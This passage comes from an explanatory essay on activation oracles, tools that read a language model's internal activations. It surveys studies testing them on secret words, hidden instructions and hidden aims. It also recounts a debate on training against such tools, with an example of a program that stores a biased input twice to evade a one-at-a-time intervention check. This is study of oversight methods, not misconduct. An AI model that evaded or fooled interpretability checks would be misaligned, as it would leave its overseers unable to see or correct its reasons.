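Here v is an activation from the target, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The formula gives the added activation the same length as the oracle's own.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the target model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the point where the activations were taken. The correct answers were objective because they came from the text or its labels, but they were facts about what the target had read, not about what had caused its decisions.

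The tests were much harder than the training. In one, the target models hinted at a secret word, and the oracle had trained only on the original model, as had Torrielli and colleagues' verbalizers. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading internal states. On another test, where models secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong, give no confidence estimates and don't reveal any mechanism.

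### Answers that the reader already knows

An oracle is a language model, so it has knowledge of its own. If the target reads "United States" and someone asks the oracle about the currency, the oracle can answer "dollar" after recovering only the country's name from the activations. Its answer would then not be evidence that the target knows the currency.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier tools of this kind on questions about currencies, sports and other general knowledge. A tool they trained to read Llama's activations answered 64% correctly, as did an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. Questions like these can't show that a tool reads anything from the target model beyond the target model's input.

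The researchers then taught a target model facts about made-up people and gave the tool activations from prompts containing their names. When the facts fitted common associations with the names, the tool identified the country of origin 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts between people, and to zero when they used invented names and answers. In the shuffled version, the tool's answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts the target had learned.

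They also tried the reverse, training the tool on the invented facts and giving it activations from a target model that had never learned them. It still named the right favourite food 45% of the time, so it was attributing its own knowledge to the target.

Karvonen and colleagues responded to this criticism with their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles for three open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had never seen these facts, so at least some of the information must have come from the activations. The low scores may be partly due to the target models, which could answer more than 80% of open questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

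### Tests and repairs in 2026

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) looked for cases in which the nearby text didn't reveal the answer. They gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a measurement, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning about both. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same classification whether or not the problem was complete, and it never identified the missing information. When they asked the oracle for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle kept suggesting 10 and 12, even when the true answer was −8,369.

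The researchers had some better results when they pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected this while the model's text still looked normal. But on subjects that Chinese models censor, an oracle given no activations sometimes revealed more than one that was given them. A later version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), therefore recommends routinely running an oracle without activations for comparison.

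In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to repair these faults. The group includes people who developed the original method and people who wrote the criticism. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 create new training data by splitting a model's chain of thought in two and writing a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. With this and some smaller changes, the oracle's score on their new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. Its answers also became less vague and contained fewer invented details.

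Bauer and colleagues argue that some of the earlier failures came from how researchers scored the oracles. On a test of whether a user's opinion had swayed a model, one oracle nearly always answered "No" and was right half the time, no better than guessing. But when one swayed and one unswayed case were picked at random, it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the swayed case 83% of the time. This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, whose comparable figure for detecting a user's influence, 60%, already measured this kind of ranking. However, they tested a larger model on only 20 prompts, so the two figures may not conflict.

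The improved oracles still often invent details. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep only answers on which at least eight replies agree. For the secret words, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it produced an answer in only 19.4% of cases. This method also misses errors that the oracle makes every time, such as a stereotype about a name.

Claude writes the new training questions from the model's visible reasoning, so the correct answers describe what the model went on to write. An oracle that predicts this well must be getting useful information from the activations. But the old difficulty returns when a question asks why the model changed its mind, because the answer comes from the text of the model's reasoning and nobody has intervened to check it.

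### Reasons that nobody measured

The impossibility theorems assume that a reward can't depend directly on the true answer, because the evaluator can't observe it. This assumption doesn't hold when Li, Guo and colleagues change an activation or remove a hint, because they observe the effect and train on it. It also doesn't hold for Plunkett and colleagues, who assign the weights themselves. In these cases, an explainer that says only what a person would find plausible loses reward whenever the measured reason is different. The assumption also doesn't hold when activation oracles are trained on facts about the text, but their training does not measure the reasons for decisions.

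The explanation still depends on the quality of the measurement. As with the replacement postcodes, the result may depend on which activation is substituted. An activation from "Rome is the capital of" may change the answer when one from "Lyon is a city in" would not. Averaging activations over several layers may also put the network into a state that it would never reach on its own. An explainer that predicts these results perfectly has learned what happens in that experiment, which may differ from what produced the answer in the normal run.

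Researchers have partly tested whether the explanations stay accurate outside training, using new features, new characters and models that learned secrets after the oracle's training. All these tests needed answers the researchers could check. A developer who wants to know whether a model has a hidden aim may have neither a measurement of that aim nor an earlier version of the model without it. When researchers trained oracles from two models that already had a hidden habit, the oracles rarely identified it.

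### Training against the instrument

Once developers can measure a network's reasons, they could also reward the network for having the right ones. The alignment researchers Rohin Shah, Ajeya Cotra and Evan Hubinger discussed this in March 2021, in comments on Cotra's draft about supervising models that know more than people do. Shah argued that if the source of feedback can see how a model reasons, developers can select models that reach right answers for the right reasons. He hoped this would select strongly against treachery.

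Cotra was wary of selecting models for looking good on the transparency tools available at the time, and preferred to keep those tools free of optimisation pressure. Her worry is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

For example, suppose a developer penalises the loan program whenever changing one internal state at a time shows that the postcode affected a decision. Training might remove the postcode's influence, as the developer intends. Or it might produce a program that stores the postcode result twice, as z₂ and z₃, and refuses the loan if either is 1. Changing only one of them would then leave the man without a loan, as under the either-or rule, so the penalty disappears although the program still refuses him because of his postcode. The program doesn't have to plan this, because training favours any weights that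 avoid the penalty.

Hubinger agreed that it would be better not to train against the tools, but thought the risk was manageable. He expected the training process to be simple enough that a good overseer could mostly avoid being tricked by it. In the example, the overseer could change the states in pairs and find the copy. Hubinger did not expect this to work against a model that was itself trying to deceive the tools, and thought developers in that position would already have lost. He wanted to use the tools during training to keep such a model from developing.

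Li, Guo and colleagues train only the explainer, so their method puts no such pressure on the target. They also propose an extension in which the target always remains identical to the explainer. Training could then improve the score by changing the target's computation as well as the explanation, perhaps into a computation that the test measures incorrectly.

A developer could train on the results of changing single states and keep the paired changes for a second test afterwards. Training would then not directly reward defeating the second test. But if the developer discards every program that fails it and trains another until one passes, this process also selects for programs that pass the second test.
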